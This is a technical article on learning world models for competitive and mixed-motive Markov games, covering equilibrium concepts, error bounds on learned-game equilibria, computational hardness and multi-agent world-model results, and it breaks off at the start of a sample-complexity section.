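# Learning World Models in Competitive and Mixed-Motive Markov Games

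## Markov games, world models and equilibria

A world model is a learned simulator, usually a neural network, that predicts what an environment will do next when an agent acts in it. The agent can practise inside the world model or use it to look ahead before choosing a move. Either way, it needs less experience of the real environment, where acting may be slow, expensive or dangerous. World models are part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward.

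Most work on world models concerns a single agent or a team with a shared goal. Racing drivers, poker players, and the attackers and defenders of a computer network fit neither description, because what is good for one is at least partly bad for another. Researchers usually model such settings as Markov games. Unlike a lone agent, a player in one of these games may face rivals who profit from making something unusual happen, so a world model that is right about what usually happens may not be good enough.

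### The game

In a Markov game several players act in one shared environment. At every step they all see the current state, choose their actions at the same moment and collect their rewards, and the environment passes to a new state. Lloyd Shapley introduced such games in 1953 as "stochastic games", a name that game theorists still use. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define one by its parts:

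- players, numbered 1 to m;
- a set of states;
- a set of actions for each player, where one choice from every set makes up a joint action **a** = (a₁, …, aₘ);
- a transition function P, where P(s′ | s, **a**) is the probability that state s′ comes next when the players take joint action **a** in state s;
- a reward function rᵢ(s, **a**) for each player i;
- a horizon H, the number of steps in the game.

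Other papers, including *Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games* (Subramanian, Sinha and Mahajan, 2021), let the game run forever and replace the horizon with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about a third of the same reward now.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the joint action. With a single player, a Markov game is a Markov decision process, the standard model of single-agent reinforcement learning. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out that moving from one player to many changes only the action, which becomes a list with one entry per player, and the reward, which becomes one number per player. Most of the difficulty comes from the change in the reward. In a zero-sum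 game, one player's gain is the other's loss. A general-sum game puts no restriction on the rewards, and it is mixed-motive when the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

A policy πᵢ gives, for every state, the probabilities with which player i picks each action. Write π for all the players' policies together. Player i's value is the expected total reward from state s onwards:

Vᵢ(s; π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(sₜ, **a**ₜ) | s₀ = s ]

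Every player's value depends on every player's policy, so there is no single number for a learning algorithm to push up.

### Best responses

The difficulty disappears as long as the other players' policies stay fixed. Player i can then average over the others' actions in each state, which gives an ordinary Markov decision process with its own transition probabilities and rewards. A policy that earns player i the most in that process is a best response to the others, and any single-agent method can search for it.

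A policy's performance against one opponent may have little to do with how good the policy is, and a small game from Garrido-Merchán shows how large the difference can be. The game has two states and a discount factor of 0.9. In state 0, the players play matching pennies: each shows heads or tails, and player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In state 1, player 1's first action earns 0 or 3, depending on what player 2 does, and the second earns 2 or −1. Play always moves to the other state after each turn.

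Suppose player 1 picks the first action 80% of the time in both states and player 2 picks it 25% of the time. Starting from state 0, player 1's value is 6.71. If player 2 instead best-responds, it always shows tails in state 0 and always chooses the first action in state 1, giving player 1 average rewards of −0.6 and 0.4 respectively. Player 1's value from state 0 then falls to −1.26, although its policy has not changed. The most that player 1 can guarantee with any policy is 4.74. The value of 6.71 therefore depends on both players' policies, as does a rising reward curve from two agents training against each other.

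### Equilibria, and how many values they have

A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent policies in which everyone is already playing a best response:

Vᵢ(s; π) ≥ Vᵢ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) for every player i, every state s and every alternative policy πᵢ′

Here π₋ᵢ denotes the policies of all players except i. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. Game theorists call an equilibrium Markov perfect when its policies depend only on the current state, and every game with finitely many states and actions has at least one such equilibrium.

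In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria give player 1 the same payoff. Let u be that player's payoff, and let (π₁, π₂) and (μ₁, μ₂) be two equilibria. Player 2 cannot lower u by switching from π₂ to μ₂, so u(π₁, π₂) ≤ u(π₁, μ₂). Player 1 cannot raise u by switching from μ₁ to π₁, so u(π₁, μ₂) ≤ u(μ₁, μ₂). Swapping the two equilibria in this argument gives the reverse inequality, so the payoffs are equal. The same inequalities make the equilibria interchangeable, so a player can use a policy from either one without knowing which the opponent has chosen. Equilibria are also easy to compute with Shapley's method, which sweeps over the states and solves a small matrix game at each, where single-agent value iteration would take a maximum. Each sweep multiplies the remaining error by at most γ.

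None of this holds in general-sum games. For example, two cars reach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. A driver who crosses while the other waits gets 3, and the one who waits gets 1. If both wait, each gets 0, and if both go, each gets −10. It is an equilibrium for the first car to go and the second to wait, worth 3 and 1 respectively, and the reverse is an equilibrium worth 1 and 3. In a third equilibrium, each driver goes with probability 3/14 and expects about 0.21. If each driver follows the equilibrium that favours them, both go and they crash.

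Policies with memory allow more equilibria. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma that Garrido-Merchán analyses, mutual cooperation pays each player 3 a round and mutual defection pays 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting forever is always an equilibrium. Cooperating until the other player defects, then defecting forever, is also an equilibrium if the discount factor γ is at least 1/2. At γ = 0.6, the defecting equilibrium is worth 2.5 to each player and the cooperating one 7.5. A policy that sees only the current round cannot threaten future defection, so it cannot sustain cooperation. This matters when judging world models in mixed-motive games, because two training runs can reach equilibria with very different payoffs even when the model has no error.

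General-sum games provide one argument for learning a model rather than only action values. Subramanian and colleagues base it on an earlier result by Zinkevich and colleagues, who built games whose only equilibrium requires the players to randomise. At that equilibrium, a player's two actions have equal value, so a table of action values doesn't show how often to choose each one. If the player uses the wrong probabilities, the other player has reason to deviate. The transition function and the rewards together contain enough information to compute the right probabilities.

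Computing a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game may take too long, even with a perfect world model. The problem is PPAD-hard even when the game is fully known, meaning it is at least as hard as a class of problems for which computer scientists doubt that any fast algorithm exists. This is the main reason much of the theory uses a weaker concept, the coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE).

A CCE is a distribution over joint policies. A shared random device draws one joint policy from it for everyone to follow. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) defines an ε-CCE as such a distribution where no player can gain more than ε by ignoring the device and committing in advance to a fixed policy, even one that depends on the past. At the bridge, a traffic light that lets each car through half the time is a CCE, and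 both drivers average 2. A driver who ignored the light would average −3.5 by always going and 0.5 by always waiting. No Nash equilibrium gives both drivers 2.

Every Nash equilibrium is a CCE, but not the other way round. Algorithms can compute a CCE efficiently, such as by linear programming or by letting the players learn with low regret. A player's regret is the gap between what the player earned over many rounds and what the best single policy would have earned against the same opponents. If everyone's average regret is at most ε, the mixture of everything they played is an ε-CCE. However, Foster and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions about PPAD, no fast algorithm that the players run independently can keep everyone's regret low in a general-sum Markov game. Efficient methods for finding a CCE avoid this problem by using shared randomness.

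### Measuring the distance to equilibrium

NashConv adds up what each player could gain by deviating alone:

NashConv(π) = Σᵢ [ Vᵢ(best response to π₋ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π) ]

In matching pennies with payoffs of plus and minus 1, if player 1 shows heads 60% of the time and player 2 shows heads 50% of the time, the expected payoff is 0 for both. Player 1 cannot gain by changing strategy, because every strategy earns 0 against a fair coin. Player 2, who wins when the coins differ, can gain 0.2 by always showing tails, which wins 60% of rounds and loses 40%. NashConv is therefore 0.2, and it falls to zero only when both players show heads half the time. For the two-state game above, with its 80% and 25% policies, NashConv from state 0 is 14.55, because player 1 could raise the payoff from 6.71 to 13.29 and player 2 could lower it to −1.26.

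In two-player zero-sum games, researchers also call this quantity the duality gap. Some prefer exploitability, which *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) defines as NashConv divided by the number of players (0.1 in the pennies example). Figures from different papers may therefore differ by a factor of two only because they use different measures.

Computing an exact best response requires traversing the whole game tree. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) estimates that two-player no-limit poker has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, which is far too many to traverse. The alternative is to train an opponent against the fixed policy and measure how much it wins. This gives only a lower bound on the policy's exploitability, since a better opponent may exist. In general-sum games, NashConv also cannot distinguish between Nash equilibria, because it is zero at all of them, including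 the 0.21 equilibrium at the bridge.

### Hidden information

So far every player has seen the full state, but poker players cannot see each other's cards, and drivers cannot see around corners. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) describes such games through histories. A history is the complete record of states and joint actions since the start of the game. Player i sees only a private record of their own observations and actions. All histories that give player i the same private record form one information set, and player i's policy must be the same for all of them.

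Rock-paper-scissors can be modeled as a sequential game in which one player throws first and the other throws without looking. At the second player's turn there are three possible histories, one for each opening throw, and they all lie in one information set. A policy that could tell them apart would win every time, but it would be of no use in the real game, where the second player can't see the first throw. A simulator of a hidden-information game therefore has to track both what has happened and what each player has seen, and give each policy only what its own player has seen.

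### What a world model predicts, and two ways to use it

The survey *Building Better Multi-Agent Systems* (Cavolowsky, 2025) divides a world model into three parts. An encoder turns observations into an internal state, a transition module predicts how that state changes when agents act, and a decoder turns the predicted state into observations or rewards. For a small Markov game, the whole model can be a table that counts how often each next state followed each state and joint action.

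A joint-action world model takes the actions of all players as input. Its estimated transitions and rewards define a complete Markov game with its own best responses and equilibria. An equilibrium of this learned game may not be an equilibrium of the real game, so NashConv has to be computed in the real game.

Agents use world models in two ways. The older is to practice on simulated experience, as in Richard Sutton's Dyna, from around 1990, which learned a transition model from real experience and used it to generate hypothetical experience to learn from. *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models* (2024) describes the training loop that developed from Dyna: collect data with the current policy, train the model on all the data so far, improve the policy inside the model, and repeat.

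The other use is search at decision time, where the agent simulates the consequences of several candidate moves from the current position and picks the best. DeepMind's MuZero mastered Go, chess and shogi this way without being told the rules.

*Dream to Control* (2019) compared planning in a world model with using the same model to train a policy. An earlier system, PlaNet, chose each action by planning in the model, while the new system, Dreamer, trained a policy on imagined sequences. On 20 control tasks with camera images as input and imagined sequences of 20 steps, Dreamer beat the other ways of deriving behaviour from the model on 16 tasks and tied on 4. These were single-agent tasks, so the ranking may not carry over to games. With several players, it matters more that a policy trained in imagination doesn't need the model during play. The model can therefore use every player's private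 data during training, an arrangement called centralised training with decentralised execution. A player that plans during play can start only from its own observations.

Dreamer-style models predict compact internal ("latent") states rather than images. Each state has a memory part, which a recurrent network updates from the previous state and action, and a random part. During training, an encoder infers the random part from the memory and the actual observation, while a second network predicts it from the memory alone, and the training objective pulls the two together. Imagined sequences have no observations, so they use the second network's prediction. An actor network chooses actions, a critic network estimates future reward, and both learn from imagined sequences while the world model stays frozen. Imagination needs little compute because it doesn't generate images. *Mastering Atari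 with Discrete World Models* (2020) reports that the second version could run 2,500 imagined sequences at once on one graphics processor. The third version, in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), learned more than 150 tasks.

### Teams with a shared reward

This approach has also worked well for teams. Deihim, Alonso and Apostolopoulou (2025), in *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built MATWM, a Dreamer-like system based on a transformer. All agents share one world model, but the model generates each agent's imagined rollouts separately. Starting from one agent's recent observations, it predicts that agent's next latent state and reward, whether the episode continues, and which actions will be legal. A separate teammate predictor uses the agent's latent history to estimate what every other agent will do, and the agent's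 policy takes these estimates as input. The transition module receives only that agent's action, so MATWM treats teammates as part of the environment and is not a joint-action model.

Deihim and colleagues tested MATWM on three suites. In the first, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a team of units fights small battles. MATWM had 50,000 steps of real play on nine easier maps and 200,000 on three harder ones. Its average win rate over the 12 maps was 61.1%, against 57.1% for MARIE and 45.4% for MAMBA, two earlier multi-agent world models, and 24.3% for the best model-free method. The lead over MARIE is small given that there were four runs per map and the spread between runs exceeded 20 points on several maps, and MARIE did better on three maps. The lead over the model-free methods is clearer, since none of them won at all on five maps. On PettingZoo, a suite with image input, MATWM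 scored 92.6 on a 20-agent task where the best model-free method scored 8.4.

When Deihim and colleagues removed the teammate predictor, the win rate fell from 65% to zero on one SMAC map with many units and from 74% to zero on another. Performance improved slightly in Cooperative Pong, where each agent mostly has to watch the ball.

Later work reports similar results. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) adds cost constraints to a cooperative world model and reports that, on the median SMAC configuration, the stronger model-free baseline needs 10 to 20 times as many real interactions as its method. *Dreaming Of Others* (2026) cautions that many cooperative systems assume that agents share latent states or imagine centrally, which avoids the problem of partial observability more than it solves it.

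In SMAC, the learning agents fight the game's built-in AI, which does not learn. By the argument about fixed policies above, this enemy is part of the environment. The learning agents share one reward, so the game reduces to a single decision problem whose action is the joint action. That problem has one optimal value and at least one joint policy that attains it, so training has a fixed target and a higher score is clearly better.

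Reaching the target can still be hard when agents act separately. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two agents share a payoff of 10 if both choose action 0, 6 if both choose action 1 and 4 if both choose action 2. The payoff is −20 if one chooses action 0 and the other action 1, and 0 for any other mismatch. If an agent's partner is still choosing at random, the agent's average payoff is −3.33 for action 0, −4.67 for action 1 and 1.33 for action 2. Two independent learners therefore drift to action 2 and get 4, whereas a central planner would choose action 0 for both and get 10. This is a coordination failure, because both agents would be better off if they switched to action 0 together.

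The third suite, Melting Pot, is less clear-cut. Deihim and colleagues chose seven of its environments as cooperative, and MATWM beat the model-free methods on all seven. But one of these environments is a version of Chicken, which has the same structure as the two cars at the bridge. The score was also the reward averaged over all agents, which can rise even when some agent would do better by deviating. Deihim and colleagues leave competitive and mixed settings to future work.

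### When interests conflict

When players have opposed interests, each must learn against opponents whose policies also change. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) found that agents that learn side by side, each treating the others as part of the environment, overfit to one another and do worse with partners or opponents from a different training run. Even among teammates, MATWM's scores sometimes dip in mid-training, and Deihim and colleagues suspect that the world model has fallen behind the agents' changing policies. A joint-action model is less vulnerable to this, because P(s′ | s, **a**) stays the same when the players change their policies. A model trained without the opponents' actions learns transitions that depend on their current policies, so it goes out of date when they adapt.

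Observing every player's actions does not protect against gaps in the data. Suppose player 1 in a one-step zero-sum game can play safe and get 1 whatever player 2 does, or make a risky move that pays 2 if player 2 chooses a and −10 if player 2 chooses b. If player 2 always chose a in the data, a learned model with no examples of b may predict 2 for the risky move in both cases. In that learned game, the risky move is better whatever player 2 does, and (risky, a) is an equilibrium with a NashConv of zero.

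If player 2 always chose a, the wrong entry would never hurt player 1. But a real opponent who notices will switch to b, and player 1 will then lose 10 instead of earning 1 by playing safe. In the real game, "risk, a" has a NashConv of 12, all of it caused by one wrong entry out of four. Subramanian and colleagues proved a bound on how far an equilibrium of the learned game can be from equilibrium in the real one, provided that the model is close to the truth at every state and joint action, including those that nobody has had a reason to try.

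## What an error in the learned game does to its equilibrium

In the learned game with the risky move, one wrong reward was enough to create a false equilibrium with a NashConv of 12. The entry was off by 12, so the harm matched the error. Subramanian and colleagues proved that in any Markov game with finitely many states and actions, the harm is at most a fixed multiple of the model's error. They describe that error with two numbers:

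- the reward error ε, which is the largest difference between a real and a learned reward over all players, states and joint actions;
- the transition error δ, which is the largest total variation distance between the real and the learned distribution of the next state, over all states and joint actions.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the least probability that has to move to turn one into the other. If the real game goes to state 1 with probability 0.70 and to state 2 with probability 0.30, and the model gives them probabilities 0.65 and 0.35, the distance is 0.05.

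Suppose a solver finds joint policies π̂ from which no player can gain more than α_opt in the learned game. (For an exact equilibrium, α_opt is zero.) Then the most that player i can gain by deviating from π̂ in the real game is αᵢ, where

αᵢ ≤ 2 ( ε + γδ · span(r̂ᵢ) / (1 − γ) ) + α_opt

Here r̂ᵢ is player i's learned reward function, and its span is the difference between the highest and the lowest reward. The theorem multiplies each discounted total by 1 − γ, so a value is a weighted average of rewards and lies within their range. On this scale, player 1's value of 6.71 in the earlier two-state game becomes 0.671.

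### The proof for one agent

The same formula holds for a single agent, and most of the work lies there. Let π* be the agent's best policy in the real environment and π̂ the policy it found in the model. Write V for real values and V̂ for values in the model. The loss from using π̂ splits into three parts:

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The middle bracket is at most α_opt, because no policy beats π̂ by more than that in the model. Each outer bracket compares one policy's value in the two environments.

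Let e be the largest such difference over all starting states, and follow the policy for one step. The rewards differ by at most ε, which counts for (1 − γ)ε on the normalised scale. The next state comes from a slightly different distribution. At worst, the model has shifted probability δ from the worst next state to the best, which changes the expected value by δ times the difference between those two states. That difference is at most span(r̂). From the next state onwards the values again differ by at most e, discounted by γ. So

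e ≤ (1 − γ)ε + γδ · span(r̂) + γe

and solving for e gives e ≤ ε + γδ · span(r̂)/(1 − γ). Two outer brackets give 2e, and the theorem follows.

The factor of 2 is needed because a model can overestimate the option the agent takes and underestimate the one it rejects. If two options have true payoffs of 1 and 1.8 and the model predicts 1.4 for both, ε is 0.4, and an agent that picks the worse option loses 0.8.

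The division by 1 − γ also reflects a real effect, because small transition errors add up over the agent's horizon. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 per step and the model predicts that the agent will stay there forever. In reality, the agent has a 1% chance at each step of moving to a state that gives no reward from then on. The model predicts a normalized value of 1, but the real value is 0.92 at γ = 0.9 and only 0.50 at γ = 0.99. The horizon is about 10 steps in the first case and 100 in the second, so the agent is much more likely to leave the state within it. If the agent with γ = 0.99 could have had a guaranteed reward of 0.99 per step instead, following the model loses about half of the value it could have obtained.

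### The proof for several players

Let π̂ be an equilibrium of a learned game. If every player except i follows π̂, player i faces an ordinary Markov decision process, one in the real game and another in the learned game. In both, the rewards and transitions are averages over the other players' actions, with the same weights because the others' policies are the same. Each reward in the average is off by at most ε, so the average is too. Likewise, the averaged transitions are off by at most δ.

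Player i's learned decision process is therefore as accurate as the learned game. Because π̂ is an approximate equilibrium of the learned game, player i's policy is within α_opt of optimal in that process. The single-agent result then applies, with one outer bracket for player i's equilibrium policy and the other for its best response. Repeating the argument for every player proves the theorem, and NashConv is at most the sum of the players' bounds.

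The argument works for opposed, shared and mixed interests. Evaluating π̂ alone would require the model to be accurate only where play goes when everyone follows π̂. But player i's best response may lead elsewhere, so the model must also be accurate when player i deviates and the others keep following π̂. Errors that appear only when two or more players deviate at once don't affect the result, which matters for learning from fixed data. Since π̂ isn't known before the model is learned, the theorem requires accuracy everywhere.

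### How large the bound is

Take rewards with a span of 1, a model whose rewards are exactly right, an exact solver and a transition error of δ = 0.01. The bound on each player's gain then depends only on the discount factor:

| γ | Steps looked ahead, 1/(1 − γ) | Bound on each player's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.18 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.38 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.98 |

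No player can gain more than 1 on this scale, so the bound is useless at γ = 0.99. Bringing the bound back to 0.18 at that γ would require a transition error of about 0.0009, or roughly one wrong prediction in 1,100.

The bound covers the worst case, and actual harm is often much smaller. In matching pennies with payoffs of plus and minus 1, player 1 wins if the coins match. Suppose the model is correct except that player 1 wins 1.4 from player 2, rather than 1, when both show heads. In the learned game, player 2 is indifferent between heads and tails when player 1 shows heads with probability p such that 1.4p − (1 − p) = −p + (1 − p), which gives p = 5/11. By the same calculation, player 2 also shows heads with probability 5/11.

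In the real game, player 1's expected payoff under these policies is 1/121. Player 1 could get 1/11 by always showing tails, a gain of 10/121. Player 2 could also get 1/11 by always showing heads, a gain of 12/121 from its current −1/121. NashConv, the sum of the two gains, is 2/11, or about 0.18. The theorem bounds each player's gain by 2ε = 0.8, and so bounds NashConv by 1.6.

The false payoff for heads makes player 1 show heads less often, because player 2 now avoids heads. In an equilibrium with randomised play, each player's probabilities are the ones that make the other player indifferent between actions. If the model had got only player 1's reward wrong, player 1 would still show heads half the time, and player 2 would do so 5/11 of the time. So an error in one player's reward can distort only the other player's policy, and checking each policy against its own player's rewards would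 miss it.

Subramanian and colleagues tested the theorem on a game with two players, three states, two actions per player and γ = 0.9. The learned rewards were off by up to 0.01 and the transitions by up to 0.05. In the real game, the players could gain 0.0053 and 0.0028 by deviating from the learned equilibrium. The formula above gives bounds of 0.83 and 0.73, which are almost as large as the spans of the players' rewards (0.90 and 0.79) and so rule out very little.

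In the theorem's proof, δ multiplies the difference in value between the best and worst next states, and the formula replaces that difference with its upper limit, the span of the rewards. Subramanian and colleagues get a sharper bound by keeping the difference itself, which can be computed from the learned game. In their example it is only 0.016 for player 1 and 0.011 for player 2, because play moves so freely among the three states that the starting state hardly matters. The bounds shrink to 0.034 and 0.030, about 6 and 11 times the real gains. Transition errors therefore do much harm only when the model confuses states of very different value.

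Total variation distance is a poor measure of model error when states are positions. If a model predicts that a car will be one centimetre to the left of where it ends up, the distance is 1, the maximum, the same as if the model had put the car in a different town. The theorem also holds with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far. The error at each step is then at most that distance times the steepness of the learned value function. If predictions are 0.1 metres off and the value changes by at most 0.02 per metre, the transition part of the bound at γ = 0.9 is 0.036. The Wasserstein distance helps less when opponents are close together, because a few centimetres can separate an overtake from a crash and the value function is steep there.

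### Payoffs may be far from any real equilibrium

If a single agent can gain at most 0.01 by changing its policy, its payoff is within 0.01 of the best possible. In a general-sum game, the players' payoffs may be far from those of any equilibrium even when no player can gain much by deviating.

Suppose two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, each gets 3, and if both choose B, each gets 1. If they differ, the one who chose A gets 1.01 and the other gets 0. A is better whatever the other player does, so both choosing A is the only equilibrium. Now suppose the model learns 0.99 instead of 1.01, an error of 0.02. Both choosing B is then also an equilibrium of the learned game. If the solver returns it, each player could gain only 0.01 in the real game by switching alone, which is within the theorem's bound of 0.04. But each player earns 1, compared with 3 at the real game's only equilibrium.

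Here the model correctly predicts that each player will get 1, but it is wrong about what a player would get by switching to A. In general, if everyone follows π̂, its predicted payoff is off by at most ε + γδ · span(r̂)/(1 − γ), as the proof shows.

Subramanian and colleagues bound how far payoffs can be from their equilibrium values in two-player zero-sum games, but leave the general case open. Let v be player 1's payoff at a true equilibrium, and suppose the players use an α-equilibrium. Player 1 could switch to a true equilibrium policy and get at least v whatever player 2 does. Since switching gains at most α, player 1 already gets at least v − α. The same argument for player 2 shows that player 1 gets at most v + α.

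For general-sum games, Doraszelski and Escobar showed in 2010 that almost all Markov games have finitely many Markov perfect equilibria, and that equilibria of nearby games approximate them. Their result doesn't specify how close the games must be. In the A and B game, errors below 0.005 cannot create the false equilibrium, but calculating that threshold requires knowing the real payoffs.

### Action values do not determine the equilibrium

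A single agent with exact action values can take the action with the highest value. In a game, this fails when the equilibrium is randomised and both actions have equal value. In *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman proved the stronger result that two games can have identical action values for every player, state and action and still have different equilibria.

Their example has two states and γ = 3/4. Player 1 chooses in state 1 and player 2 chooses in state 2, and each can either keep play in the current state or send it to the other. In state 1, keeping gives a reward of 1 to player 1 and 0 to player 2, while sending gives 0 to player 1 and 3 to player 2. In state 2, keeping gives 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, while sending gives both players 0. If player 1 always sends, player 2 prefers to send, but then player 1 prefers to keep. If player 1 always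 keeps, player 2 prefers to keep, but then player 1 prefers to send. In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 sends with probability 5/12.

The table below shows the game with two of player 1's rewards changed. Player 1 gets 1 instead of 0 for sending, and 4 instead of 3 when player 2 keeps. Values are plain discounted totals.

| | Original game | Changed game |
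|---|---|---|
| Player 1's action values in state 1 (keep, send) | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Player 1's action values in state 2 (keep, send) | 7, 3 | 7, 3 |
| Player 2's action values in state 1 (keep, send) | 4, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Player 2's action values in state 2 (keep, send) | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Player 1's value in state 2 | 5.33 | 4 |
| Probability that player 2 sends | 5/12 | 3/4 |

Every action value is the same in the changed game, but player 2 has to send almost twice as often. If player 2 kept sending with probability 5/12, player 1 could gain about 0.54 from state 1 by always sending. A learner that has only the action values, even perfect ones, cannot tell which game it is in. Zinkevich and colleagues note that storing state values as well might get around the problem. It does in this example, because player 2's probability of sending can be worked out from player 1's value in state 2. A joint-action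 model with learned rewards also avoids the problem, because the two games differ in their rewards.

### Players who solve the game separately

The theorem applies only to a complete set of policies from one equilibrium, so it does not cover players who each solve the game separately, even if the model is perfect.

Even when the model error is zero, players can end up out of equilibrium if their solvers return different equilibria. Suppose two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, they get 2 and 1. If both choose B, they get 1 and 2, and if they differ, both get 0. Both matching outcomes are equilibria. There is also a randomised equilibrium, in which player 1 chooses A with probability 2/3, player 2 chooses A with probability 1/3, and each has an expected payoff of 2/3. Suppose each player has the exact model and plays its own part of the equilibrium that its correct solver returns.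 If player 1's solver returns "both A" and player 2's returns "both B", player 1 plays A, player 2 plays B, and both get 0. NashConv is 2, because either player could gain 1 by switching alone.

Agreeing on a selection rule in advance may not help. If both players always take the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, the two matching outcomes tie at 3, so players who have learned separate models can choose different equilibria because of errors of 0.01. Subramanian and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that one planner solves the learned game for everybody. They call it more interesting to let each player sample and solve alone, but leave this case aside because the equilibria are not unique.

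Training the players together in one model avoids the mismatch but does not guarantee a good equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán analyses a game with two equilibria, one worth 3 to each player and one worth 4. The players revise their choices independently, usually towards the better reply and occasionally at random. As the randomness fades, they spend 99.995% of the time at the equilibrium worth 3, because its action is safer when the partner might do something else. This preference comes from the learning rule, so more data or a better model would not change it.

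Two-player zero-sum games are again an exception, because players with separate world models don't need to agree on an equilibrium beforehand. Suppose each player separately finds an α-equilibrium and plays its own half. Player 1's policy earns at least v − α against the opponent policy from the same run, and changing that opponent policy can lower the payoff by at most α more. Player 1's policy therefore guarantees at least v − 2α against any opponent. The same argument applies to player 2, so the two policies together have a duality gap of at most 4α.

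### Finding an equilibrium of the learned game

The bound includes the solver's error α_opt, which is easy to check when the learned game is small enough to solve exactly. The check holds the other players' policies fixed, solves player i's decision process in the model, and measures how much player i improves. Finding joint policies that make α_opt small is harder.

Shapley's method, which works for two-player zero-sum games, has no reliable general-sum counterpart. Zinkevich and colleagues considered the natural extension, which solves each state's one-step game for an equilibrium and uses the resulting values in the next sweep. In the keep-or-send game, started from values of zero, the values cycle and never converge to the equilibrium, whichever rule picks the one-step equilibria. If the players follow the cycle's policies in turn, they are in a kind of equilibrium, because no player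 gains by deviating. In random games where the players moved simultaneously, one version of the method settled into such a cycle about 99% of the time. On 26% of the games with 10 states and 3 actions, none of the methods they tried reached a stationary equilibrium.

A better method may not help in the worst case. Finding a Nash equilibrium in two-player, one-step general-sum games is PPAD-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class of problems where a counting argument guarantees that a solution exists without showing where it is. For example, in a huge network of one-way streets where every junction has at most one road in and one road out, a route that starts somewhere must also end somewhere, but finding the end may take a very long time. According to *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2021), finding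 equilibria of Markov games in stationary policies is also PPAD-complete, so adding states does not move the problem into a harder class.

Zero-sum rewards no longer make equilibria easy to compute once there are three players. Any two-player general-sum game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who has no choices to make and whose reward is the negative of the other two players' total. Garrido-Merchán notes that equilibria are still easy to compute in the exceptional case where the game breaks up into zero-sum games between pairs of players.

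These results assume that PPAD problems have no fast algorithm. Proving this would also settle P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. That question was still open in December 2026 (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity blog, 2026). The results also concern the worst case, but Subramanian and colleagues computed the equilibrium of their three-state game without trouble.

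Many methods compute a CCE instead. In a one-step game its conditions are linear inequalities, so a linear program finds one quickly. With a finite horizon, the solver can work backward from the last step, solving one linear program per state and using the resulting values as the players' future rewards one step earlier. The solver can cut off an infinite-horizon game once the remaining discounted rewards are small. At γ = 0.99, rewards after the first 459 steps account for less than 1% of the value.

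The resulting policies depend on the step number as well as the state, and this dependence is essential. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) distinguishes stationary policies, which use only the state, from non-stationary ones, which also use the step number. Garrido-Merchán reports that finding even an approximate stationary CCE is PPAD-hard with two players who take turns. If the CCE must hold from every starting state, the proof needs no further assumption. If it only has to hold from the game's usual start, the proof relies on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which says roughly that satisfying most of the constraints in such a problem is as hard as satisfying all of them. This assumption may no longer be needed, since *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) cites an OpenAI manuscript from September 2026 titled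 *The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture: A quasilinear reduction*. According to *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026), the problem stays hard even when only one player controls how the state changes.

Subramanian and colleagues state their robustness theorem for equilibria in independent policies, but the proof also works for a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). The three-part split compares a player's value from following the correlation device with the player's value from switching to one fixed policy while the others keep following the device. Each value differs by at most e between the real and the learned game, so the same bound holds.

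Settling for a CCE has two drawbacks. First, the players need shared randomness when they play. Without it, as Foster and colleagues also show, any algorithm that keeps every player's regret low in an unknown game needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the number of players, even if one program controls them all. Second, a CCE only guarantees that players can't gain by deciding to ignore the device before they see what it has drawn. Suppose the device in rock-paper-scissors always gives both players the same throw, chosen at random. Every round is a tie, and a player who ignores the device and always throws rock still averages zero, so this is a CCE. But a player who sees "rock" and throws paper wins every time.

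Neither drawback matters in a two-player zero-sum game. If each player independently plays its own marginal of the mixture, the result is a Nash equilibrium. In the example, each player then throws rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, and they need no correlating device.

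## How many samples a two-player zero-sum game takes

The robustness theorem takes the model's error as given and doesn't address how much data a learner needs to make that error small. The most complete answer is for two-player zero-sum games with finitely many states and actions. *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Zhang, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) analyses the most obvious method, which is to estimate the game by counting and then solve the estimate as if it were the real game.

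The results in this section assume query access, meaning the learner can choose any state and pair of actions and sample the next state. Most papers call this a "generative model", a term unrelated to generative AI. The game has S states, player 1 has A actions and player 2 has B. The learner knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. From here on, ε is the accuracy the learner wants, not an error in the rewards.

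### Counting and planning

The method has three steps:

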